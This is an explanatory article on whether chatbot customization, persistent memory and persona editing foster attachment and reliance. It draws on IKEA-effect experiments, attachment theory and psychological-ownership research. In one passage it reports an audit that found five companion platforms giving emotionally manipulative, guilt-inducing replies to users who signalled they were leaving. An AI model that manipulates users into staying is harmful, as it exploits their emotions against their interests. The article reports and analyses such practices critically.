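# How customization, memory and persona editing affect attachment to AI systems

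## The features, the bond and the argument that links them

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical model trained on a very large body of text to predict how passages continue. General-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a conversation partner with a name and a personality.

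Users can pick a chatbot's name and tone, write it a personality and a past, and let it collect information about them over months. Some researchers and consumer groups worry that these features make people attached to a chatbot and lead them to rely on it more than is good for them. The worry draws on consumer research, which finds that people tend to overvalue things they have worked on and things that feel like theirs. Whether the same happens with chatbots has to be tested, and several separate steps in the argument must hold for it to be true.

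### How memory and persona settings work

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same for every user. The model produces each reply from the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. A chatbot can bring up last month's job interview, or keep up the manner of a gruff ship's captain, because other software adds text to the window before the model replies.

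Persistent memory is information about a user that a system keeps and uses across separate conversations. Developers build it in several ways and often combine them.

- **Saved facts.** During a chat the model picks out statements worth keeping, such as "has a sister in Leeds". The software adds them to a list and pastes the list into the context of later conversations. Users can usually read the list and delete entries.
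- **Conversation summaries.** A model condenses past conversations into a few paragraphs and renews them from time to time. A summary covers more ground than a list of facts but loses detail, and any mistake in it carries over into later chats.
- **Retrieval of past messages.** The software keeps the old messages themselves and looks up only those that bear on the new one.
- **Intake profiles.** The user answers a questionnaire at sign-up, and the answers go into the context from the first day.

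Retrieval usually works by turning each stored message into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the user types a new message with vector *q*, the software compares it with each stored vector *m* by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

A value near 1 means the messages are close in meaning, and the software copies the few highest-scoring messages into the context. So a user who mentions an interview in March may get a question about it in June if something in the June conversation resembles the March message. Otherwise the old message stays in storage. Memory can also change the examples or tone of an answer without the user noticing, in which case the user has little reason to feel remembered.

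Persona settings also reach the model as text added to the conversation. Custom instructions are a note from the user ("be brief, don't flatter me") that the software adds to every conversation. A preset personality is a similar note that the developer wrote and the user picks from a menu. A user-written character is a longer text with a name, a backstory, a way of speaking and perhaps some sample dialogue. Persona editing means writing or revising any of these texts.

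Products differ mainly in which of these methods they offer users. OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT in 2023 and saved memories in 2024. In April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, and that August it added a menu of preset personalities. Anthropic gave Claude a search over past chats in August 2025 and, that autumn, a memory summary that users can read and edit. In 2024 Google introduced Gems, versions of Gemini with standing instructions from the user, and in 2025 it let Gemini refer to past chats.

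Companion apps go further toward a relationship. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes how Replika users customize an avatar and a name and choose a relationship type, such as friend or romantic partner. They can create several characters, and conversation memory gives the relationship continuity. Character.AI is built around characters written by users. A user writes a name, a greeting and a description, and can make the character public. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) lists customizable personality traits and adaptation to the user's preferences among the common features of companion apps. Companies revise these options often, while the underlying methods change more slowly.

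Since memory and persona are both text in the context window, it is more useful to distinguish changes by who makes them. **Customization** means changes the user makes deliberately, such as choosing a name or writing a backstory. **Personalization** means changes the system makes by itself using stored information about the user, such as writing a summary overnight. Typing "remember that I'm vegetarian" or correcting an entry on the list of saved facts falls somewhere between the two.

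Only customization requires deliberate effort, but users also help shape personalization. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a person using a chatbot with memory is responding in part to a version of it that their own earlier messages helped create. Their framework is theoretical and offers no new data on whether users notice or care about this contribution. They also include memory design and silent model updates among the forces that outsiders control and users mostly cannot see. Even a user who writes every line of a character may therefore not control how it behaves later.

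Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes a case involving both customization and attachment. A 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, whom Tait calls Vera, began using AI in 2023 for small tasks such as calculating the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a version of Claude customized as Theodore Trovato, a dark-haired 38-year-old who liked woodworking. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. Her story is equally consistent with the idea that building a persona creates a bond and the idea that a growing bond gives a person reason to build a persona.

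### How many people report a bond

Many more people use chatbots for company than report feeling attached to one. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* cites a recent US and UK survey by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli, in which nearly 80% of respondents aged 18 to 34 reported some experience using chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34, the group with the highest rate, said they felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds with entities* cites a study of teenagers in which a third used AI companions for social interaction and one in ten found the AI conversations more satisfying than human ones.

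A single chat would count as "some experience", so that figure may overstate companionship use. The figure for bonds may be too low, since Replika users often hesitate to tell others about their AI relationships after negative reactions, according to earlier research that Manoli and colleagues review. Even with generous allowance for both errors, most people who have tried a chatbot for company do not report a bond with one, and any account of how attachment arises has to explain why.

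The type of product doesn't fully determine attachment either. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Participants described deep attachment while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. Because the researchers recruited heavy users, the study doesn't measure how common this is among ordinary users. The findings are still a reason to study memory and persona settings in assistants as well as in companion apps.

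### Attachment and its neighbours

In developmental psychology, attachment is a lasting bond with a particular partner. The person seeks closeness to that partner, turns to it for comfort, draws security from it and feels distress at losing it. Public discussion and some research confuse attachment with several other things. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) criticizes the literature for treating trust, reliance, attachment, problematic use and dependence as points on one continuum when they are different processes. The criticism seems right, because it is easy to describe a user who shows any one of these without showing the one next to it.

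| Notion | Meaning | A user who meets it, but not the next one down |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Enjoying the system or thinking well of it | A student finds a chatbot funny and would swap it for another tomorrow without regret |
| Attachment | A lasting bond with this particular partner | A widower talks every evening to a character he named and misses it during outages, but never takes its advice |
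| Reliance | Acting on the system's output or turning to it for help | A programmer uses a chatbot's code after running her own tests on it |
| Overreliance | Reliance beyond what the system's quality or the user's interests justify | A traveller copies visa rules from a chatbot unchecked, and feels nothing when the service goes down |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the system to manage one's feelings, so that its absence impairs the user | A man cannot calm down after a quarrel without his chatbot, but opens it only then and closes it when he means to |
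| Problematic use | Use that the person cannot control and that damages daily life | A player stays up until four with dozens of role-play characters, fails her courses, and cares about none of them |

The rows are not ordered by severity, since the player in the last row has no attachment. Hours of use also don't show which group a person belongs to. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role for the AI in managing one's emotions.

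The term "emotional dependence" needs particular care because it sounds clinical. Psychologists use it for a pattern of excessive reliance on another person's affection, sometimes with compulsive behaviour and the loss of other sources of support. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (2026), a systematic review, says that the evidence does not establish this pattern as a clinical disorder with AI companions.

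Researchers can easily confuse attachment with addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 scoping review of problematic artificial intelligence use, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Only three treated it as a matter of emotional relationships. The other five used addiction frameworks, though they were examining something close to attachment. A high score in such a study could indicate either fondness for the AI or impairment.

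Attachment includes some emotional reliance by definition, not only because of careless labels. Turning to a partner for comfort is part of what attachment means, and it is also a way of relying on that partner. This definition doesn't settle whether attachment also leads people to use a chatbot more, take its advice on health or money, or check its answers less.

### The dispute over the four markers

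Attachment theory began with the bonds between infants and their caregivers, and researchers later extended it to adult couples and, more loosely, to pets and objects. They identify an attachment by four markers. *Proximity maintenance* is wanting to stay physically or psychologically close. *Separation distress* is upset when the partner is lost or unavailable. A partner is a *safe haven* when the person goes to it for comfort under stress, and a *secure base* when the relationship makes the person feel secure enough to function and explore the world alone.

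In a May 2026 working paper, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that users of AI companions show evidence of all four. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarizes the paper in *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. As evidence of proximity maintenance, De Freitas cites a study of 14 Replika users, who routinely used the chatbot at lunch or before bed and sometimes spent hours with it. In another study, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects". They respond to the user, which a celebrity or a keepsake does not, and they are always available and carry little risk of rejection, unlike a friend.

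He distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that brings anxiety and may arise when a companion becomes inconsistent, for instance after an abrupt app update. He does not conclude that every user becomes addicted or that attachment is harmful in itself.

A 2026 review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* is more sceptical. According to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they accept that people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots. But the 12 studies they reviewed do not show that these connections amount to true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The studies instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

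The two positions are closer than they look. De Freitas asks whether the markers appear among users, and they do. To show attachment in the full sense, a study would have to find the markers together in the same person, directed at the same partner, and lasting over time. Fourteen people's bedtime routines cannot show this, since a routine fits habit as well as proximity maintenance. A closeness rating is good evidence of how the relationship feels to the user, but closeness is not one of the four markers. People who choose a companion app may also have differed from users of assistants before they started.

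Separation distress is similarly ambiguous. A person may be upset at an outage because they have lost a useful service or because they have lost a particular partner. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, builds on that difference, suggesting that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. One test is to give the user an equally capable chatbot without the original's name, character and history. If the distress goes away, it was about the service.

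The secure base is probably the hardest marker to establish. A secure base helps a person function better when away from it. If chatbot use makes someone withdraw from other people, which is the usual worry, the chatbot is failing as a secure base, however strongly it meets the other three markers. The cases that worry people most may therefore be partial attachments. This is a reason to treat attachment as a matter of degree and to ask which markers a given study found.

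The word "addiction" calls for similar care. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) notes that researchers had already produced at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. It asks for convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control, among other things, before anyone applies the label. By contrast, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed Reddit users' accounts and sorted them into escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". These accounts are good evidence that some people experience their use as addictive, but people who post about an addiction are a self-selected group, so the study doesn't show how common the experience is. Of the three types, only pseudosocial companionship has much to do with attachment to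 a partner.

### The argument in four premises

The case for concern about customization, memory and persona editing is a causal chain:

1. The features make users invest effort in a system and come to feel that it is theirs.
2. Effort and ownership raise attachment.
3. Attachment raises reliance.
4. The added reliance tends to harm users.

Published warnings usually link the features directly to harm. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) argues that the features that make companions feel supportive, including persistent memory, risk crowding out practice with real relationships. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organization BEUC and a Sciences Po law clinic, draws on tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It lists memory, emotional mirroring, humanlike design and constant availability as features that create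 relationship-like use and put users at risk. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites an earlier review of 37 studies, which named personalization and adaptation among the factors behind a "pseudosocial bond" that risks emotional dependency.

All three combine memory or personalization with other features. A companion app that remembers its users also flatters them, answers at any hour and presents itself as having feelings. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an audit of five major companion platforms which found that all of them used emotionally manipulative replies when users signalled that they were about to leave, for instance by making them feel guilty. Such relationship-seeking behaviour, which encourages users to bond with an AI system, could produce attachment in a user who never customized anything. If the combination does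 harm, memory or a user-written persona isn't necessarily the cause. Splitting the argument into premises makes it possible to check.

Premise 1 is easiest to believe of a user who spends a weekend writing a character. It is much less obvious for a preset personality, which takes one tap to choose, or for a memory summary, which takes no deliberate work. Effort also doesn't always come with psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" regardless of who legally owns it. Someone may work hard on a persona and still regard it as the company's property, or feel that a chatbot is theirs merely because it knows a lot about them.

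Premise 2 relies on a finding about objects that may not apply to partners. The IKEA effect is people's tendency to value a thing more when they have made or assembled it, but a person can value a bookshelf highly without going to it for comfort. Evidence for the premise would have to show that effort raises the markers of attachment, and a higher price or a warmer opinion would not be enough. People may also write backstories because they are already attached, as could have happened with Vera.

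Premise 3 is partly true by definition because attachment includes comfort-seeking, as noted above, so the interesting version concerns other kinds of reliance. That reliance could also have a different explanation. An assistant that remembers a user's dietary needs and unfinished projects gives more useful answers, and the user may turn to it more for that reason alone. Reliance would then rise with memory even though attachment played no part, and much of it might be sensible.

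Premise 4 introduces the value judgement, and is the premise most likely to be true of some people and false of others. AIBM itself cites early studies in which some users reported less loneliness and better mood, and suggests that the risk is concentrated among heavy users, who are often vulnerable and isolated. A feature could leave the average user unharmed, or slightly better off, and still seriously harm a small group. The claim that a feature "tends to harm" therefore needs evidence of both the average effect and who is harmed most.

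If any step in this argument is false, the argument fails, but the features might still do harm in another way. For example, a detailed memory could make a chatbot more persuasive even if the user felt no bond with it.

### Reading the experiments

Most of the research so far cannot test such a chain. Yan collected 22 first-hand empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI and related constructs. Yan graded sixteen as giving weak support for claims about what leads to what, six as giving moderate support, and none as supporting a firm causal model. Yan worked alone and excluded preprints and working papers, so the count is only a rough guide to the field. Many of the studies surveyed people only once. Such a survey can show that lonelier people score higher on dependence, but not whether loneliness led them to the chatbot or the chatbot made them lonelier.

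A **randomized trial** deals with this by assigning people to groups at random. Researchers might give 500 people a chatbot with memory and 500 the same chatbot without it. The two groups will then be alike on average in loneliness, age, enthusiasm for technology and everything else, including things nobody measured. If their attachment differs a month later by more than chance would explain, the memory caused it. A four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which Fabes and colleagues describe, compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice in this way.

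Different studies use different questionnaires, so researchers convert results to a common unit. The **standardized effect size**, *d*, is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

*d* = (mean with the feature − mean without it) / standard deviation

Suppose attachment scores run from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the averages are 3.4 with memory and 3.1 without. Then *d* is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. By a common convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random person from the memory group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. With a *d* of 0.8, this would happen about 71% of the time.

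Any trial studies a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. A **95% interval** is a range that expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With 500 people in each group and a *d* of 0.2, the interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.32. With 50 in each group, it runs from about −0.19 to 0.59, which is compatible with a slight reduction, no effect, or a medium-sized increase.

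How much we can learn from a null result depends on the width of its confidence interval. A small trial that finds no effect may have missed a substantial one. A large trial with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 shows that the average effect was close to zero under that trial's conditions.

Effects shrink along a chain of causes, which makes them harder to detect. Suppose that a persona editor raises ownership by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of ownership raises attachment by 0.4, and that each standard deviation of attachment raises reliance by 0.3. If the editor affects reliance by no other route, its total effect on reliance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations. Each link is fairly strong, but a trial that compared only reliance, with and without the editor, would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

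## Effort: why people value what they have worked on

The premise that effort raises attachment rests mostly on experiments with cheap household goods and toys. The best known are in *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011), which named the effect after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. The researchers had people build boxes, fold paper and put together Lego sets, then measured how much they would pay for what they had made.

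### Boxes, origami and Lego

In the simplest experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. Each student then bid the most they would pay for the box, and the experimenters drew a price at random. Only students who had bid at least that price bought the box, and they paid the drawn price. Because a bid determined whether a student bought the box but not what they paid, nobody gained by misstating what it was worth to them.

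Builders bid $0.78 on average, 63% more than the other students' $0.48. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.50. Nobody could customize the box, so a better fit to the builder's taste doesn't explain the difference. The standardized difference in bids is about *d* = 0.6, but with so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 1.15.

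In the next experiment, people in a student centre folded an origami crane or frog and bid up to a dollar for it, offering 23 cents on average. Other visitors, who didn't know who had folded the pieces, bid 5 cents for the same origami and 27 cents for pieces by two experienced folders. The builders valued their amateur work about as highly as outsiders valued expert work. To check whether builders bid high only to keep cranes they knew were poor, the researchers had another 14 students bid on their own cranes and guess what the average student would offer. These students bid 19 cents and guessed 21, so they seem to have believed that others would share their opinion.

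In a third experiment, researchers paired 118 students and gave each member of a pair a different Lego set of 10 to 12 pieces. Both students then placed sealed bids on both sets, and the higher bidder for each set bought it.

| What the student did | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received the set ready-built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

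Only the students who had built a set and left it assembled bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. Taking the set apart removed most of the premium, although a buyer could have rebuilt it quickly.

In the last experiment, 39 students worked on an IKEA box, and some had to stop before the final two steps. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average, and those who stopped bid $0.59. The difference was similar for people who called themselves do-it-yourselfers and people who didn't. Norton and colleagues conclude that labour raises value only when it succeeds. The experiment shows that finishing matters, but nobody received a ready-made box, so it doesn't show that an unfinished box is worth no more to its builder than a ready-made one.

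### Three explanations and what sets them apart

*Effort justification* is the oldest explanation. It comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people dislike inconsistency between what they do and what they think, and adjust their opinions to reduce it. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women joined a discussion group after a very embarrassing initiation, a mildly embarrassing one, or none. The discussion was dull, but the women who had gone through the severe initiation rated it more highly than the others did.

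The other two explanations put less weight on the work itself. The competence explanation is that people value a finished object as evidence of their skill in building it. The ownership explanation is that work makes a thing feel like "mine", and people value what is theirs. This resembles the endowment effect, the higher price people put on things they already own. All three explanations predict that builders will usually pay more, so only more specific predictions can distinguish them.

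| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Effort justification | More work brings more value, even for a reward that the person did not make |
| Competence | The premium needs success, and it shrinks when people have just affirmed their worth in some other way |
| Ownership | The premium rises and falls with the feeling that the thing is "mine", whoever did the work |

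The Lego experiment counts against the simplest form of effort justification. Students who built a set and took it apart did more work than those who only built one, but they bid less for it. Norton and colleagues also use this result to argue against ownership as the explanation, since the same students had spent more time handling the set. That argument is weaker, because taking a set apart could easily end the feeling of owning it, and a later study found that it did.

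### Evidence for competence

*Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012) tested the competence account directly. In the first experiment, students who built a Lego car bid $1.20 for it, while students given the same car ready-built bid $0.57. Builders also felt prouder of the car and were keener to show it off. When the researchers controlled for these feelings, the effect of building on bids fell by about half and was no longer significant. Builders were also in a better mood, but mood did not explain their bids.

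This is only moderate support, because the researchers did not assign pride at random. Someone who values a Lego car for any reason may say they are proud of it.

Their second experiment is more informative. Students ranked 11 personal values, then wrote about either their most important value or the one they had ranked ninth. Psychologists use writing about an important value to strengthen people's sense of their own worth. All the students then built or inspected an IKEA box. Among those who had written about their ninth value, builders bid $0.72 and non-builders $0.46. The premium disappeared among those who had written about their most important value, with builders bidding $0.49 and non-builders $0.58. Neither of the other accounts gives much reason to expect this. But the result was only just statistically significant, so it would be good to see it repeated in a larger sample.

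Mochon and colleagues also found that doubting their competence makes people more likely to want to build things themselves. After four very hard maths problems, 58% of participants said they would rather assemble a bookcase themselves than get it preassembled, compared with 33% after easy problems. People otherwise mostly avoid the work. In a separate group of 51, 92% said they would generally pay more for preassembled products.

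If the same holds for chatbots, people who feel inadequate in other parts of their lives may be overrepresented among users who write elaborate characters. Persona editing would then be associated with vulnerability even if it didn't cause it. However, a hypothetical choice about a bookcase is weak evidence for how people use chatbots.

### Evidence for ownership

A German replication supports ownership over pride as the explanation. In *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) tested 103 students using bracelets woven from small rubber bands. One group chose a ready-made bracelet and wrote about it, while the other four groups made one. Barth's dissertation, *Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior* (2019), reprints the article and gives the averages for each group.

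| Group | Average bid | Feeling of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a ready-made bracelet | €0.29 | 1.58 |
| Made a bracelet | €1.65 | 3.77 |
| Made one that the company might produce | €2.06 | 4.04 |
| As above, but stopped halfway | €1.53 | 2.93 |
| As above, but took it apart at the end | €0.66 | 2.71 |

Feelings of ownership statistically accounted for a little over half of the difference between the first two groups, but pride accounted for none of it. Mochon and colleagues asked about pride in the product, whereas Sarstedt and colleagues asked how accomplished, confident or successful people felt in general. These general questions may not have measured the relevant kind of pride.

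Destroying the bracelet lowered both the bids and the feeling of ownership, so the dismantled Lego sets do not rule out ownership as an explanation. Stopping halfway had less effect than Norton and colleagues' work suggests. Students with half a bracelet still bid about five times as much as those who had chosen a ready-made one. They bid less than students who finished, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 20 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −€0.60 to €1.65, so finishing could still matter a good deal.

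Walasek, Rakow and Matthews (2017), in *When does construction enhance product value*, separated the effects of building a product from those of legally owning it. In the first of their three experiments, 168 volunteers assembled a small science kit, assembled a different kit, watched a video of someone assembling it, or did none of these. They learned only afterwards whether the completed kit belonged to them. Across the three experiments, the rise in value was largest and most consistent among owners who had built the product themselves. Building a similar product sometimes raised value slightly, as expected if a general feeling of competence plays a part. Among people who didn't own the product, building it had little effect.

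This is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, in which people bid on boxes and cranes they had built but did not own. Unlike those bidders, non-owners in the study by Walasek and colleagues chose between the kit and a sum, and did not have to spend their own money. That difference may matter, but it is hard to see why it would hide a premium, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

### Experiments with children

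In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018) varied effort and ownership separately with children at a science museum. The children made foam monsters by sticking pieces onto a body. Five- and six-year-olds valued a monster they had built more than an identical one they had not. Playing with a monster or drawing it did not have this effect. Three- and four-year-olds showed no clear preference for their own work.

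The researchers then gave 128 five- and six-year-olds either five or ten pieces to attach. Half of the children kept the monster they had built, and the others gave it up and received a different one as a reward. To measure how much each child valued a monster, the researchers asked the child to divide ten coins between it and another toy. Children who attached ten pieces did not value the monster more than those who attached five, contrary to what effort justification predicts. This was a weak test, since sticking eyes on a monster is fun and takes a minute or two, and a child may not think of it as effort that needs justifying.

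Children valued their own monster above an identical one even when it was a reward that someone else had made. On average, they added 1.09 coins to the value of their own monster over the session and nothing to the identical one. As expected, they valued monsters they had built more than rewards, but the difference was not significant.

Legal ownership was not necessary either. In another study, 64 children learned before they started that they could not keep the monster and would put it up on the museum wall. They still added 0.92 coins to the value of the one they had built. Marsh and colleagues take this as evidence against ownership as the explanation, but it mainly concerns the right to keep a thing. A child can hang a monster on a wall and still think of it as "mine". The researchers also suggest that a creation becomes part of its maker's self-image, which is close to what other psychologists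 mean by psychological ownership.

These experiments support effort justification least, because neither adults nor children valued things more when they had put in extra work. Competence and ownership probably both contribute, and they are hard to separate, since successfully making something is one way it comes to feel like one's own.

### How large the effect is

*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023), a dissertation, combined the results of 55 studies with 5,454 participants. Across the 45 studies that measured valuation, the average effect of building the product was *d* = 0.57 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.69). The 17 studies that measured liking gave the same average, with a wider interval. An effect of this size means a randomly chosen builder would value the product more than a randomly chosen non-builder about 66% of the time.

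The true figure is probably lower, because journals are more likely to publish striking results, and small studies with weak effects go missing. Pelled found signs of this with several statistical tests. Adjusting for the estimated results of the missing studies lowered the average to 0.38, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.51. Such corrections are rough, but even the corrected estimate is clearly above zero.

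The individual results also varied far more than chance would produce, and Pelled looked for features of the studies that might explain this. The average effect was similar whether people customized the product or only assembled it (0.58 and 0.56), and whether the product was mainly for pleasure or for practical use (0.60 and 0.56). Studies in which participants only pressed a button to start a 3D printer had a lower average effect (0.34, against 0.61 for the rest), but there were only seven of them and the difference was not significant.

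Pelled found only one interaction, and it is relevant to software. When people made things by hand, the effect was larger without customization (0.75) than with it (0.44). When they made things on a computer, it was larger with customization (0.63) than without it (0.29, not clearly different from zero). A user-written persona seems to belong in the group of customized things made on a computer, but many studies in that group had people design physical goods on a screen, such as T-shirts, skis or watches. In one of the few studies of actual software, Lior Fink and Daniele Geldman (2017) found that people who had built a mobile app would pay no more for it than people who had not, and that those who also had to design it would pay less.

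Pelled's results support ownership as the explanation. Across the 13 studies that measured feelings of ownership, building increased valuation more where it increased those feelings more. Pelled suggests that effort may matter only because it triggers a sense of ownership. A comparison between studies can't establish this, because the studies where people felt the most ownership may have differed in other ways, such as using more appealing products. It also can't rule out competence as an explanation, since only four studies measured how building affected people's view of themselves.

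### From objects to chatbots

A chatbot differs from a storage box in several ways, and each creates trouble for a different explanation.

A user can go on revising a character for years, whereas a box is finished once the last panel is in place. If the premium requires a completed object, as Norton and colleagues believe, a chatbot may never gain it. But a user who has rewritten a ship's captain six times and finally gets him to sound gruff has succeeded without finishing, and may be proud of it. The competence account therefore still holds in a narrower form, in which a persona gains value when it works and loses value when it keeps slipping out of character. The ownership account fits unfinished personas more easily, because the students with half-made bracelets already felt more ownership than those who had chosen a ready-made one.

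A company can also undo a user's work by updating a model in a way that changes how a character talks. The user is then in roughly the position of the students whose Lego sets were taken apart. Going by the experiments, the extra value users place on their own work should then fall, yet complaints after such updates seem to suggest that people care most when they lose what they made. Both can be true if users are complaining about losing a partner rather than a piece of work, but then the IKEA effect doesn't explain the complaints.

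The biggest difference between a chatbot and a box someone has built is that the chatbot responds to its user. The box is identical to anyone else's, so any extra value its builder sees in it must be subjective. A persona that someone has spent a weekend on may suit them better than the default, so it isn't irrational to prefer it. To isolate the effect of effort, an experimenter would have to hold the quality of the conversation constant, for example by giving two users the same persona and letting only one of them believe they had written it.

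It is also less clear whose achievement the character is, because the user may write 200 words while a model that a company spent a great deal to train generates the answers. Norton and colleagues suggest that when many people contribute to a project, such as the Linux operating system, each may feel less ownership, and their labour may do less to increase how much they value the result. Mochon and colleagues cite earlier marketing research suggesting that customers who help to produce something may credit themselves when it goes well and blame the company when it doesn't. A user could therefore stay proud of a persona through many bad conversations, though they might think less of the company.

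Effort justification did not explain people's attachment to objects well, but it is better suited to products that can talk, because its classic 1959 experiment was about joining a group of people. A user who has spent months explaining their life to a chatbot might decide that the relationship must be worth it, much as the women in that experiment decided that a dull discussion was interesting. The experiments with boxes and monsters are a weak test of this idea because the work in them was brief and fairly pleasant.

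The lack of a price matters less, because none of the explanations for the effect depends on money. Children who rated monsters by pointing at smiling or frowning faces showed the effect too. Users seldom bid for a chatbot, and a subscription costs the same whether or not they have written a character. Researchers could still ask users how much money they would accept to have a persona deleted, or how long they would wait for it to come back.

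The gap between valuing a thing and being attached to it is much harder to close. None of the experiments described here tested for any of the four markers of attachment, and they measured value in the same session in which people built the objects. Norton and colleagues thought their dull storage boxes were unlikely to inspire deep emotional attachment, yet people who built the boxes still valued them more.

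Competence seems an especially weak explanation for attachment. If people value a creation because it shows their skill, another success should do nearly as well. In the experiment by Mochon and colleagues, writing a short essay about personal values was enough to remove the extra value people placed on what they had made. Attachment is to one particular partner, and it would be surprising if a writing exercise made someone stop missing that partner. Effort justification could improve a user's opinion of a chatbot, but that is also less than a bond. Ownership, in the sense of a thing becoming part of its maker, comes closer because it gives a reason why one particular character should matter and why losing it should hurt. It does not explain why anyone would turn to that character for comfort.

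## Ownership: when a chatbot feels like mine

People can feel psychological ownership of things they haven't bought. An office worker may talk about "my desk", or a tenant about "my kitchen". In *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2001) tried to explain this feeling among employees, who may come to regard a project or a whole company as theirs even if they own no shares.

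Their theory proposes three motives for wanting this feeling: to have an effect on one's surroundings, to define and express oneself, and to have a place of one's own. The feeling can develop when a person gains control over the thing, comes to know it intimately, or invests themselves in it. One of these routes can be enough, but ownership should be stronger when several combine.

### The three routes in a chatbot

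Chatbots offer something on each route, though each also has an obstacle.

| Route | How a chatbot can supply it | What works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The user sets the name and manner, edits saved facts and deletes chats | The model writes the replies, and the company can change the model |
| Intimate knowledge | Over months the user learns the character's habits, jokes and weak spots | An update can make this knowledge out of date |
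| Investment of oneself | The user writes a backstory, confides in the chatbot and spends time on it | A preset personality or an automatic summary takes almost no work |

Persistent memory fits the second route badly. In the theory, the owner comes to know the thing, as a driver learns that a car's clutch sticks on cold mornings. A chatbot with memory instead stores information about its user, who may learn very little about the chatbot.

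Memory might still create ownership in another way. Most of what the software stores is about the user's own life, so a long memory could feel like a part of oneself stored on a company's server, which would be a form of self-investment. Being able to read and correct the saved facts also gives the user some control. If this is right, a visible, editable memory should create more ownership than a hidden one, even when both lead to the same replies. But the theory doesn't imply that being known by something makes it feel like one's own, and being known is closer to what people value in a friend or an old family doctor.

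*Exploring human-SAV interaction using LLMs* (2025) suggests that the routes to ownership don't always lead to it. The study tested conversational agents for shared autonomous vehicles, which passengers use but don't own. Nobody told the participants about the theory, yet 22 of them mentioned familiarity, intimacy or privacy in their own words, and ten mentioned a feeling of control. But when asked four direct questions about ownership, they expressed little of it. It is hard to feel that a shared car is yours when the next passenger gets it too, so a private companion may produce a stronger feeling of ownership.

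Control is also a problem for any product that acts by itself. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Effects of Intelligent Products on Psychological Ownership*, examines how smart products reduce people's sense of ownership and their intention to buy. A vacuum cleaner that plans its own route leaves its owner with little to do. A chatbot that writes every line of the conversation might weaken its user's sense of ownership in the same way.

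### The mug experiments

Research on the endowment effect suggests that people value a thing more when they own it. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) provides the best-known evidence. In the first experiment, half of a class of 44 Cornell students each received a coffee mug that cost $6 at the campus bookstore. The owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy.

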